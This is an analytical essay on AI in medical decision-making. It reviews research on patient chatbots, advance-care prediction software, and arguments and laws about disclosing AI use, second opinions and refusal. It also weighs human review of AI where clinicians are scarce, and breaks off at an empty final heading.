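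Studies without a comparison group can be especially misleading. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' decisional conflict fell from 43 to 9 with a conventional aid and counselling, and from 57 to 10 with counselling alone. After adjustment, the aid made no difference to patients' scores. A hospital that surveyed patients before and after they used a new AI tool could easily attribute to the software an improvement that came from talking with a nurse.

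### What people achieve with a chatbot at home

Many patients now consult a chatbot before they see anyone at a clinic. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this helps. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

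When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those using one, and named a relevant condition more often.

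A model working alone could solve roughly 95 cases in 100, but the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. About 25 of those 95 cases were lost because the user and the model failed to exchange the necessary information. In about 35 more, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the user left it out of the final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot would say. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told they needed emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark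 room.

The second loss is harder to blame on the users. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 39% were correct, so users did barely better than if they had picked at random from the suggestions. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between a migraine and a brain haemorrhage when a chatbot mentions both.

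The participants were acting out a scenario, but a person with a real headache would know more about it and have a stronger reason to keep asking questions. The trial also measured whether people recognised a problem and sought the right care, which comes before any choice between treatments. It therefore tests whether chatbots inform people, but provides little evidence about the other two outcomes.

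### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Even the 2024 models in that trial could name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main cause of the users' difficulty. Newer models have much more of that knowledge, but a better model would have to detect what the user had left out and prompt for it, as doctors learn to do when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66.

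*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.5, on deciding how urgently a patient needs care. When a case lacked the information to decide, the models still often advised non-urgent care instead of asking a question. They also often rated urgent cases as less urgent than they were. These scores call for some caution, because *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and other models of its generation, found that a test's format affects how badly a model appears to do.

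Neither of these tests involved people using the models, so they can show that a fault persists but not how much it affects users. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with users simulated by a language model, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and the simulated results only weakly predicted which conversations would go wrong. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* still relied on the trial by Bean and colleagues for its evidence about patients. We therefore don't know whether the gap has narrowed, and finding out would take a similar trial with current models and real users.

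Some evidence suggests that the way a chatbot structures the conversation affects how prepared patients feel for an appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in Google's health app, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had minimal instructions. The other, more structured chatbot asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect at the appointment and helped draw up a list of questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 74% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit and 81% felt confident that they knew what to ask, compared with 57% and 67% of those who used the other one.

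That could help patients take part, because a patient who arrives with questions is harder to leave out. The bus driver might have asked which treatment would let him keep driving. But the main results concern how people felt before the appointment. A survey two weeks later asked whether they had raised the topics on their list, but the responses covered only 95 conversations. The researchers analysed only 802 of the 5,960 people they had randomised, mainly because most never started a conversation. All the researchers worked for Google. The study compared one chatbot with another, so it also can't show whether either was better than writing questions down by hand.

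Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the conversations judged the structured version more comprehensive, but their ratings did not significantly correlate with the patients' own. A conversation that looks thorough to a doctor may not leave a patient feeling ready, so a hospital would need to measure both thoroughness and how ready patients feel.

### Preferences for a time when the patient cannot speak

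Some patients can't take part in decisions because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Advance care planning lets people record their wishes beforehand, but a form filled in years earlier may not fit the situation. Relatives often have to guess what the patient would want, and *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found they are wrong in about a third of cases.

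Sim and colleagues built a prototype called ACPAgent to test whether software could express a person's treatment preferences for them. Fifteen people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, told it which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. For each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, they then decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. After each decision, ACPAgent, which ran on GPT-4o, gave its own answer with reasons, and the participants said whether they agreed.

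They agreed with the software's answers in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But that figure overstates how well the software predicted their wishes, because they read its reasons before saying whether they agreed. Their first choices matched its answers in only 56 cases (75%). In the other nine cases where they agreed, they had first chosen the opposite and then changed their minds.

ACPAgent matched 56 of the 75 published choices (75%), but a rule giving everyone the majority's answer in each scenario would have matched 53. The rule has an advantage because it is based on the same choices it is tested against, and 15 people are too few for a firm comparison. Still, the study gives little evidence that ACPAgent's answers reflected what distinguished one person from another, which is the purpose of having it speak for someone.

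Sim and colleagues think the nine reversals show that the software's reasoning helped people reflect. That may be right, since people also change their minds after a good conversation with a doctor. The people in the study may equally have deferred to a fluent argument. Someone can ask them why they changed their minds while they still have capacity, but once they lose it, nobody can find out whether they would have accepted the software's reasoning.

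### Does a predicted preference express the patient's agency?

A prediction of what a patient would want can express her agency only if it is based on her own judgement. Suppose a woman records in the software that she would not want resuscitation once she could no longer recognise her children, and her doctors read this years later. The software is passing on her decision, much as a written directive would. If she had never recorded such a wish, the software might still predict that she would refuse resuscitation, on the grounds that most women of her age with her illness do. That prediction may be correct, but it is based on other people's choices rather than a decision she made.

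*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a review of 44 papers, found that ethicists disagree about how AI affects patient autonomy. Some argue that accurate predictions increase autonomy because more patients get the treatment they would have wanted. Others fear that autonomy suffers when statistical correlations replace ethical deliberation. The two sides are partly discussing different outcomes, since an accurate prediction can help doctors follow an unconscious patient's values without involving her in the decision.

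If a patient can no longer speak and left no instructions, using software to predict what she would want takes no agency away from her, because she can no longer make this choice. The realistic alternative is a relative's guess, and if the software proved more accurate, ignoring it would be hard to justify. Its prediction would still only be evidence for the person deciding on her behalf, who may know that she was unlike most women her age. If she can speak, even with difficulty, doctors take away her agency when they use the prediction to avoid asking her.

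Preferences also shift. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their settings during a single workshop, as new scenarios brought up dependence, cost or family conflict. One said that the scenarios, unlike a multiple-choice form, showed how "minute nuances" could alter her choice. This suggests a more modest use for such software, which some participants proposed themselves. It could help people work out and explain their wishes while they still can. The record should then keep a person's first answer separate from any answer they gave after seeing the software's recommendation, so that a relative who later has to decide for them can tell which answers the software may have influenced.

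## Must patients be told about the software, and may they refuse it?

The bus driver's urologist never mentioned that software had ranked his treatments. The driver might think he was entitled to four things: to know about the software, to have someone explain what it did, to contest the ranking or get a second opinion, and to have his care planned without it. Each needs its own argument, because even if the urologist should have told him about the ranking, it doesn't follow that the hospital must run a separate clinic for patients who don't want software used in their care.

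Patients often don't know about the software. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three ophthalmologists who had used AI decision support said their patients were unaware of it because it ran in the background.

### The argument from informed consent

Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* that US law should require doctors to mention AI. The argument starts from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 case about a young man who was paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant when deciding on treatment. Lawyers call such information "material". About half of US states use this standard, and most of the others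 require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

1. Doctors must disclose material facts.
2. Courts already treat the identity and role of the person making a medical judgement as relevant to a patient's autonomy.
3. When AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, it changes who or what makes that judgement.
4. Therefore, AI's part in the judgement is a material fact, and patients should be told about it.

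Rodriguez supports premise 2 with cases in which one surgeon replaced another, a trainee took part, or a hospital sent a scan elsewhere for interpretation. A woman who agreed to an operation by one surgeon has grounds for complaint if another performs it, even if the operation goes perfectly. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the software being dangerous, and would apply even if the software were better than the doctor.

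Rodriguez proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, under which clinicians must acknowledge AI once it is no longer just a background tool and contributes meaningfully to the judgement. The rule does not require anyone to explain the software's technical workings, give patients a veto over it, or offer human-only care. It supports the right to know, but the rights to contest and refuse need other arguments.

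The comparison with surgeons is the weakest of the three, because a surgical patient has allowed a particular person to cut into their body, whereas most patients never choose or meet their radiologist. The outsourced scan is a closer match, at least if the software effectively reads the image and the radiologist only signs the report.

Courts may not accept the argument. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Under *Canterbury*, a patient who sues must also show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if properly informed, which few people harmed by AI-assisted care could do. The rule may therefore be more useful as hospital policy or professional guidance, two of the routes Rodriguez suggests, than in lawsuits.

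### The argument against a duty to disclose

Hospitals already use a great deal of technology without telling patients. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) observes that doctors don't usually discuss automatic electrocardiogram readers or online summaries of medical evidence, although both affect treatment. In a discussion republished by NDTV, the physician David Kao pointed out that outside companies may process MRI scans and that nobody asks patients to consent. He wondered which uses should require consent.

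Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, argues that clinicians do nothing wrong by staying silent about decision-support software. He considers the main reasons for disclosure and rejects each one:

- If a tool is unsafe or biased, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it. Asking patients to accept the risk moves responsibility onto them.
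- If a tool is opaque, a doctor who discloses it still can't explain its answer.
- If a tool contains value judgements, so do textbooks, and doctors don't list the textbooks that influenced them.
- If many patients would change their decision on hearing about AI, that doesn't make the information material. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would have no duty to disclose their sexuality.

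Hatherley also fears that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to avoid accountability. A hospital that has told patients about a poor tool may claim it has done its duty.

Existing consent forms make this fear plausible. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) describes "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a stack of standard terms or go without care at that clinic. Patients rarely read or understand these forms, so adding a line about AI would protect the hospital more than the patient. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and colleagues also warn that disclosing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

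These are good arguments against telling patients about everything, but they are less convincing about software that shapes the advice a patient receives. Unlike a doctor's sexuality, the goal of the ranking bears on whether surgery suits the bus driver. The software also differs from a textbook because it calculates an answer for one patient and shows it to the doctor before she has formed a view.

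Hatherley considers the threat from values built into the software negligible as long as the clinician knows what they are and discusses the options responsibly. The bus driver's urologist did neither. Hatherley could reply that the urologist's mistake was the poor consultation, not her silence about the software. That is true, but the bus driver had no way of noticing the mistake, and one sentence about the ranking would have given him something to ask about. The law can also require disclosure without letting it reduce the hospital's liability.

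Honesty is a separate reason to disclose. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that clinicians should answer questions about AI truthfully, and should mention it to a patient who cares about it even if most people would not care. But patients may not ask, because they may not realize that AI is involved.

### What patients want to know, and what it does to trust

In a single-centre survey reported in Briody, Singh and colleagues' *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, 96% of respondents wanted to know if AI was used to interpret their scans. Most also wanted to be asked for consent, with 53.4% preferring written consent and 33.6% verbal consent. The survey may overstate demand, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI may care about it more than others do, and because it is easy to say yes to more information.

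Views in interviews are more varied. One participant in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of the doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know because the software would have influenced the doctor's opinion. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, some patients wanted reassurance that the technology was safe and certified, while others cared only about their results. In focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, many participants wanted to hear about AI before anyone used it in their care.

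Disclosure can reduce trust in the doctor. Hatherley wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence that people's distrust of algorithms extended to those who use them. But in 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde published an experiment in which more than 1,200 US adults saw invented advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even when the AI only did administrative work. The differences were modest, and reactions to an advertisement may not apply to a doctor the patient already knows.

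Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may see secrecy about the software as disrespectful or self-interested. A doctor also can't justify withholding a relevant fact on the grounds that patients would trust her less if they knew it. The finding is a better reason to explain the software well. One of the ophthalmologists thought patients might even feel safer knowing that a machine had supported a doctor who was "only human".

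### What should the explanation contain?

A patient who is told only that "AI was used" may not know whether it typed the notes or chose the treatment. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. More technical detail probably wouldn't help. Ankolekar cites research in which too much technical detail led patients to defer to the doctor, and reports that 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty using health information.

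In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm say that patients who want to challenge a diagnosis need different information: how the system uses data, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between software and staff. Most patients need only Ankolekar's list, but a hospital should have the rest ready for anyone who asks. Neither list fully covers the goal behind the ranking, which the bus driver most needed to hear.

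### The right to a second opinion

Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to protect themselves against harm, and that AI will inevitably cause some harm through errors and bias. A patient who refuses AI avoids those errors but loses its benefits. A second opinion lets the patient keep the benefits and possibly catch a mistake.

Doctors make mistakes too, so Ploug and Holm need a reason for giving patients a right to refuse AI in particular. They argue that a patient can ask a doctor to think again, whereas a program that no longer learns will give the same answer to the same data. Automation bias and loss of skill may also make the treating doctor a poor check on the software. The point about identical answers fits an image classifier better than a language model, which may change its answer for no good reason when someone questions it.

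The second opinion could come from another AI system, if it is independent of the first. Suppose two programs each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10 cases out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case, and when they agree they will be right 81 times out of 82, or about 99%. If they share half of their errors, perhaps because they were trained on the same scans, both will be wrong in five cases, and when they agree they will be right 85 times out of 90, or about 94%. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes two systems independent enough.

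A second program could be useful for a diagnosis but might not have helped the bus driver. If it also ranked treatments by survival, it would put surgery first again, and he would still not know whether surgery suited his job. He needed another urologist who had not seen the ranking and would ask about his work. A second urologist costs more than a second program, so Ploug and Holm think health systems might eventually offer only an AI opinion.

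### Why rights as well as risk rules?

Ploug and Holm object that risk-based rules such as the EU's AI Act reduce harm across a population but give individual patients no way to protect themselves. They add that regulators can't predict how much automation bias a system will cause in a particular hospital, or how a change in the rules will affect individuals. They also find the approach paternalistic because someone other than the patient decides which risks are acceptable.

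Ploug, Holm and three colleagues developed this criticism in a 2025 Royal Society of Medicine commentary, *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. They proposed rights to request an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to seek a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without consent. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* similarly finds that the Act lets people complain about infringements but largely sidelines patients.

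Individual rights protect only the people who use them. A patient who is very ill, hurried or not fluent in the doctor's language may be both most at risk from a biased tool and least likely to request a second opinion. Ploug and Holm accept that risk-based rules are necessary and want rights to supplement them.

### May patients refuse?

A patient might refuse to let software decide alone, or to let it contribute at all. Ploug and Holm defended the broader right in 2020, partly because patients may have rational concerns about AI's effect on society, such as a few companies controlling diagnosis. Hatherley replies that people also have rational concerns about managed care, the US system in which insurers control treatment costs, but have no right to opt out of it. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) objects that Ploug and Holm's argument would require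 hospitals to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational. The paper instead bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, and would limit it where refusal required harmful or futile treatment, cost too much, or deprived other patients of adequate care.

Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish between asking a hospital not to do something and asking it to provide something else. A patient has a strong claim when asking that no outside company process their records, but a weaker one when asking for extra staff to do the software's work by hand. Temsah and colleagues suggest that clinicians first find out what worries the patient, then explain which uses of AI they can avoid and what difference that would make.

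If AI-assisted care is better, a patient who refuses it may do worse. That is a reason to explain the consequences, but not to overrule a competent patient. Refusal can also be sensible if nobody has tested the software on people like the patient. The cost to others is a better reason to limit the right to refuse, because a hospital that kept a full set of older equipment for a few objectors would have less to spend on everyone else.

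*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out that a right to refuse is worth little without an alternative. If the only clinic in town uses the software for every patient, refusing it means going without care. Ploug and Holm would add a right to choose a fully automated diagnosis when it is likely to be better than one involving a doctor.

### Which laws require disclosure?

US federal law imposes no general duty to disclose AI in health care, as Knutsson reports in *AI disclosure in healthcare*, and state laws vary. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes the one sentence that sets out the state's rule. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* identifies two duties already in force under European law.

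| Law | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2026 | A patient interacts directly with an AI system | Notice, unless it is obvious |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | AI is used in the patient's care | Notice |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188, since September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations | Notice |
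| California, Assembly Bill 3030, since January 2025 | Generative AI writes a clinical message that no licensed provider reviews | Notice and a way to reach a person |
| Rhode Island, since June 2026 | AI documents a visit | Notice, and a check of the notes |

These laws mostly establish a right to know. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives patients a right to an explanation when a high-risk system shapes a decision, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. It does not cover a treatment recommender that is high-risk because it is a medical device, though Ankolekar reads the Act as giving this right for high-risk systems in general.

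The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Most clinical AI falls outside this right because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice read the right more broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right not to be subject* considers what the ruling could mean for medicine. By the same reasoning, a ranking that urologists nearly always followed might count as an automated decision, but the ruling was about credit.

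### Three tools, three answers

All four entitlements are easy to grant for a note-taking tool. The doctor can say before the visit starts that software will listen and draft the notes, and the patient can later read the notes and correct a misheard drug name. If the patient refuses, the doctor can turn the tool off and type. The patient may have a strong reason to refuse, such as not wanting a supplier to process a conversation about an abortion or an addiction. Rhode Island's law covers the notice and the check, but its operative sentence gives no right to opt out, and Mondaq's *Rhode Island Becomes First State To Require AI Scribe Disclosure* notes that the law sets no penalties.

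**An image-reading tool that reorders a worklist.** Suppose software moves urgent-looking scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If each scan takes ten minutes, a patient who drops from third place to thirtieth waits four and a half hours longer. Refusing the tool would hardly help that patient, because the software would still move other people's scans ahead. Exempting one patient could also delay someone with a bleed in the brain. A general notice beforehand is probably enough. But if a scan waited too long and the patient was harmed, the hospital should tell the patient that software had ranked the scan low, since they could not otherwise question the ranking. Hospitals should also disclose more if radiologists start to treat a low position as a sign that the scan is normal, because the tool is then influencing the diagnosis. Rodriguez's rule would then apply, though a hospital may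 find it hard to notice when this starts to happen.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the software recommends treatments, because it affects which option the doctor presents as best. The urologist could have told the bus driver that a program ranked surgery first because it was designed to maximize survival, and that his job wasn't a factor in the ranking. That would have taken a few seconds and given him a reason to ask about the other treatments. The ranking could also affect what insurance covers, which any patient would want to know. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an insurer that lets the doctor choose freely but pays only for what the software recommended.

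Refusal is harder, because the hospital had produced the ranking before the patient arrived and the urologist could not forget it. To give him a real choice, the hospital would have had to ask whether he wanted the software used when it booked the appointment. Otherwise, the closest alternative is an opinion from a urologist who hasn't seen the ranking.

The Texas and Italian laws would require someone to tell the bus driver about the software. Rhode Island's law would require disclosure only if the same software had just typed up the visit. California's Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect in January 2027, requires clinics to protect the clinician's independent judgement when AI informs care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). That would help the urologist disagree with the software's ranking, but the bus driver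 could still leave without knowing about the ranking.

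## Does the requirement hold where clinicians are scarce?

The World Medical Association wants physicians to review every AI output, but much of the world has too few physicians to do this. The OECD's *Health at a Glance 2025* (2025) reports an average of 3.9 practising doctors per 1,000 people across its members, most of which are rich countries. Africa averages 0.26 per 1,000, according to the data site Intelpoint. A town of 50,000 people would have 195 doctors at the first rate and 13 at the second. Rural areas often have fewer than the average suggests because health workers tend to concentrate in cities (Our World in Data, 2026).

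The shortage extends beyond doctors. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) puts the African region's workforce at 46% of what it needs. Yet an estimated 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed in 2024, equal to about a sixth of the shortage projected for 2030. Hiring them all would help a great deal but would not end the shortage.

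### The case against requiring expert review

Some legal scholars argue that the requirement is impractical where software fills a gap in expertise instead of supporting an expert. One of their examples is Ubenwa, an app that detects birth asphyxia (a dangerous lack of oxygen around birth) in remote parts of Nigeria with no medical experts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Review makes care safer only if the reviewer has the medical expertise to judge the software's output.
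2. Many clinics use the software because nobody there has that expertise.
3. A rule requiring expert review would therefore keep the software out of those clinics or turn the review into a formality.
4. The right to health covers access to care as well as its quality.
5. Therefore, governments should ensure quality in some other way.

Premise 1 is too strong. A nurse with no training in radiology can't tell whether a faint shadow is a tumour, but she can see when an image is blurred or belongs to another patient. She can also see when a child the software rates as stable is struggling to breathe. The value of her review depends on which kinds of mistake the tool makes.

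Premise 2 is true of many clinics, but an off-site expert may still be reachable by phone. Premise 3 depends on how the rule is worded. The World Medical Association's version would keep the software out. UNESCO's might not, since a nurse could make the final decision. Human-on-the-loop monitoring wouldn't require anyone at the clinic to approve each case. The argument is therefore much stronger against requiring a physician in every loop than against requiring human oversight in general.

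The same scholars base their alternative on the human right to science. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. They interpret this as requiring governments to remove laws that block access without good reason, certify and regulate medical AI before clinics use it, and provide legal remedies for people it harms. The state would carry out the oversight that a rural clinic can't. They draw on China's approach, which promotes medical AI as a way to widen access in rural areas, and contrast it with the EU's emphasis on controlling risk.

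The right to science gives a government reason to make useful tools available, but it is not evidence that a particular tool is useful. Vaccines and laboratory tests are also applications of science, and a health ministry with a small budget may do more good by buying those. Certification can't replace everything a reviewer does. Even if a regulator has established that a tool is right 90% of the time, only someone at the clinic can see that it is wrong about a particular patient.

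Regulators also need experts. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 21 people who develop or study health AI in 13 countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Colombia. The interviewees considered human oversight indispensable. They also described a lack of formal training in AI ethics and governance among developers, regulators and researchers, and a heavy reliance on foreign experts. The interviewees all work on AI and were recruited mainly from projects with the same Canadian funder, and nurses and patients might have described different problems.

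Still, a shortage of experts is much easier to fix at a regulator than in clinics. A country that can't put a doctor in each of 3,000 clinics may be able to assemble 20 people to test a tool for all of them. Their work would have to continue after launch. One interviewee's team reviews its system's answers every day and reworks the poor ones, and clinics don't have to provide staff for this oversight.

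### Is the alternative really no care at all?

Tuncdogan, Acar and Car (2025) object to the usual comparison between AI and doctors. They say that most people who stand to benefit will be comparing AI doctors with "the only alternative – nothing" (quoted in the blog post *My vision of decentralised healthcare*, 2025). Blease makes the same point in *Dr Bot*, saying that debates about AI tend to compare it with the very best doctors, a luxury most people don't have.

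An invented clinic shows how much the comparison matters. Each week 200 people come with problems that a tool can diagnose, and the tool is right in 85% of cases. A doctor has time to review 40 of the cases. She corrects half of the tool's errors in those 40 and never overrules a correct diagnosis.

| Arrangement | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor must review every case | 37 | 3 | 160 |
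| The tool works alone | 170 | 30 | 0 |
| The doctor reviews the 40 least certain cases | 180 | 20 | 0 |

Compared with mandatory review, the tool working alone gives 133 more people a correct diagnosis and 27 more people a wrong one. It therefore does more good than mandatory review unless a wrong diagnosis harms someone at least about five times as much as a correct one helps, with both measured against having no diagnosis. Using the wrong cream for a rash does far less harm than that. Telling parents that their child has flu when she has meningitis might do that much harm if they would otherwise have set out for the hospital.

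The third arrangement does better than either of the others. This result assumes that 20 of the tool's 30 errors are among the 40 cases where its confidence is lowest. Real tools' errors may be less concentrated in low-confidence cases, although Decision2Care's mistakes did fall mostly among its less confident diagnoses. The scarcity of doctors is therefore a reason to choose carefully which cases they review, rather than to do without them.

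Many people where clinicians are scarce already get some care. They see a nurse, buy something from a pharmacist or make a long journey. The WHO report found that health workers in the African region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in only 40% of those. So about 25 patients in 100 get both. Another 38 are not correctly diagnosed, and 37 are correctly diagnosed but get the wrong treatment or none.

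Those figures weaken the case on both sides. A worker who misses more than a third of diagnoses is a weak safeguard against a tool's diagnostic errors. But a tool that only diagnoses would not help the 37, and it could make things worse for people who already have some care. Someone who spends a week's wages on a needless test, for example, would have been better off with no advice. Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* describes research in which chatbots were more likely to give extra tests and prescriptions to older and wealthier patients, and warns that chatbots without oversight could raise costs and deepen inequality.

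### Does local knowledge still matter if there is no doctor?

Five main arguments support keeping people in charge even where clinicians are scarce, but some lose more force than others when the alternative is having no doctor.

**Imported software may not fit local patients.** ICTworks warns that a diagnostic tool trained mainly on Western populations may miss conditions common in the tropics. One participant in the interview study described a model with 99% accuracy that was of little use in practice.

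This is a strong reason to test software locally, but a weaker one for reviewing each case. Suppose the tool misses 30% of cases of a disease instead of the 10% its maker reported. A nurse who sees two patients with the disease a month wouldn't notice, but a study of a few hundred local patients would reveal the problem. She would notice if the tool kept recommending a drug that the clinic no longer stocks.

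The main study of Vara AI, a German program that reads mammograms, took place in a screening programme where two people read each scan. A hospital with only one radiologist would use the software without that second reader. Vara AI's maker is extending it to Egypt and India, but in *Trustworthy AI in Health*, Colbert, Druga and colleagues report finding no published results from either country. They also say nobody has repeated the German findings with radiologists who are less experienced or have heavier workloads, and who may be more prone to automation bias.

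Colbert and colleagues consider independent checks of Vara's fairness infeasible because its design is proprietary. That is true of checks that require looking inside the program, but a health ministry could learn a lot by running it on old local scans with known outcomes, and could refuse to buy it if the company wouldn't allow that.

**Errors are harder to catch where second opinions are rare.** Mussie argues that time pressure, short staffing and having no colleagues to consult can make it rational for an individual clinician to rely on software even when doing so is ethically risky. In a large hospital, a pharmacist and a senior doctor may review a wrong recommendation before it reaches the patient, but a nurse working alone may act on it without anyone else checking.

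The comparison with having no doctor partly reverses this argument, because the software may be a lone nurse's only second opinion. It can catch what she misses, as it did with the baby's heart murmur at Penda Health, but it gives a second opinion only if she has already formed her own.

**Local staff answer for systems they can't inspect or change.** Mussie describes a tool that a foreign company built, trained on patients elsewhere and validated against criteria set elsewhere. When its advice contributes to a bad outcome, local practitioners have to explain the outcome to the family. The profits and the authority to redesign the system stay abroad.

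An AI tool's threshold can flag more patients than a local laboratory can test. Suppose a company sets its tuberculosis tool to flag 20 of every 100 people with a cough, which suits a city with plenty of laboratories. A district laboratory that can test only five of those 20 must leave 15 waiting, and the nurse has to tell them. She may have no way to change the threshold and no figures showing which five are most likely to be ill.

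This complaint stands even if patients are better off than they would be with no care, because the burden falls on the nurse. She may now be blamed for accepting a wrong diagnosis from the tool, whereas nobody blamed her before for failing to make a diagnosis that required a specialist. A government that justifies the tool by its benefit to patients should therefore also protect the staff who use it, for example by requiring the supplier to accept liability for design faults and to let local clinicians adjust thresholds.

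**Discounting what local people know can wrong them.** The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it an epistemic injustice when someone is wronged "specifically in their capacity as a knower". Mussie thinks this can happen when hospitals treat the output of a model developed outside Africa as superior to local clinicians' judgement or to what patients say about themselves.

In one of Mussie's examples, software ranks patients at a rural clinic for referral to a distant hospital. An elderly widow gets a low priority because her medical risk is moderate. Her clinician knows that the only person who can travel with her is available only briefly, and that a delay may mean she never goes.

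Trusting a program over a nurse is fair when the program answers the question more accurately. If it reads X-rays better than she does, she should give its reading more weight. But it is unjust to ignore what she knows for a bad reason, such as her rank or the lack of a box for it on the form. In the widow's case, the clinician is present and has the decisive fact, so the absence of doctors doesn't justify ignoring it. The hospital could let staff raise a patient's priority and record why. It would also need to check how they used that power, because each time they raise one patient, another moves down the list, and that patient may have nobody to speak up for them.

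**Poor patients shouldn't have to accept a lower standard.** In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times), the Indian physician Rajiva Gupta cites a test on simulated records in which an autonomous system was 87.8% accurate at diagnosis, compared with 78.1% for physicians. He still thinks India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. He would automate low-risk administrative work first and use software for clinical tasks only after testing and auditing it on Indian patients.

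If a tool would help people who have no other care, withholding it in the name of equality leaves them worse off without giving anyone a doctor, which is a serious objection to a ban. But over time, a government that can point to an app in every village may feel less pressure to hire nurses. According to the WHO report, closing the workforce gap would cost about US$4 more per person per year. Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035* reports that African health ministers have adopted a strategy to close part of the gap. Because the shortage results partly from spending decisions, a permit for unreviewed software should have an expiry date and be reconsidered as staff numbers grow.

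### Is individual review mostly symbolic?

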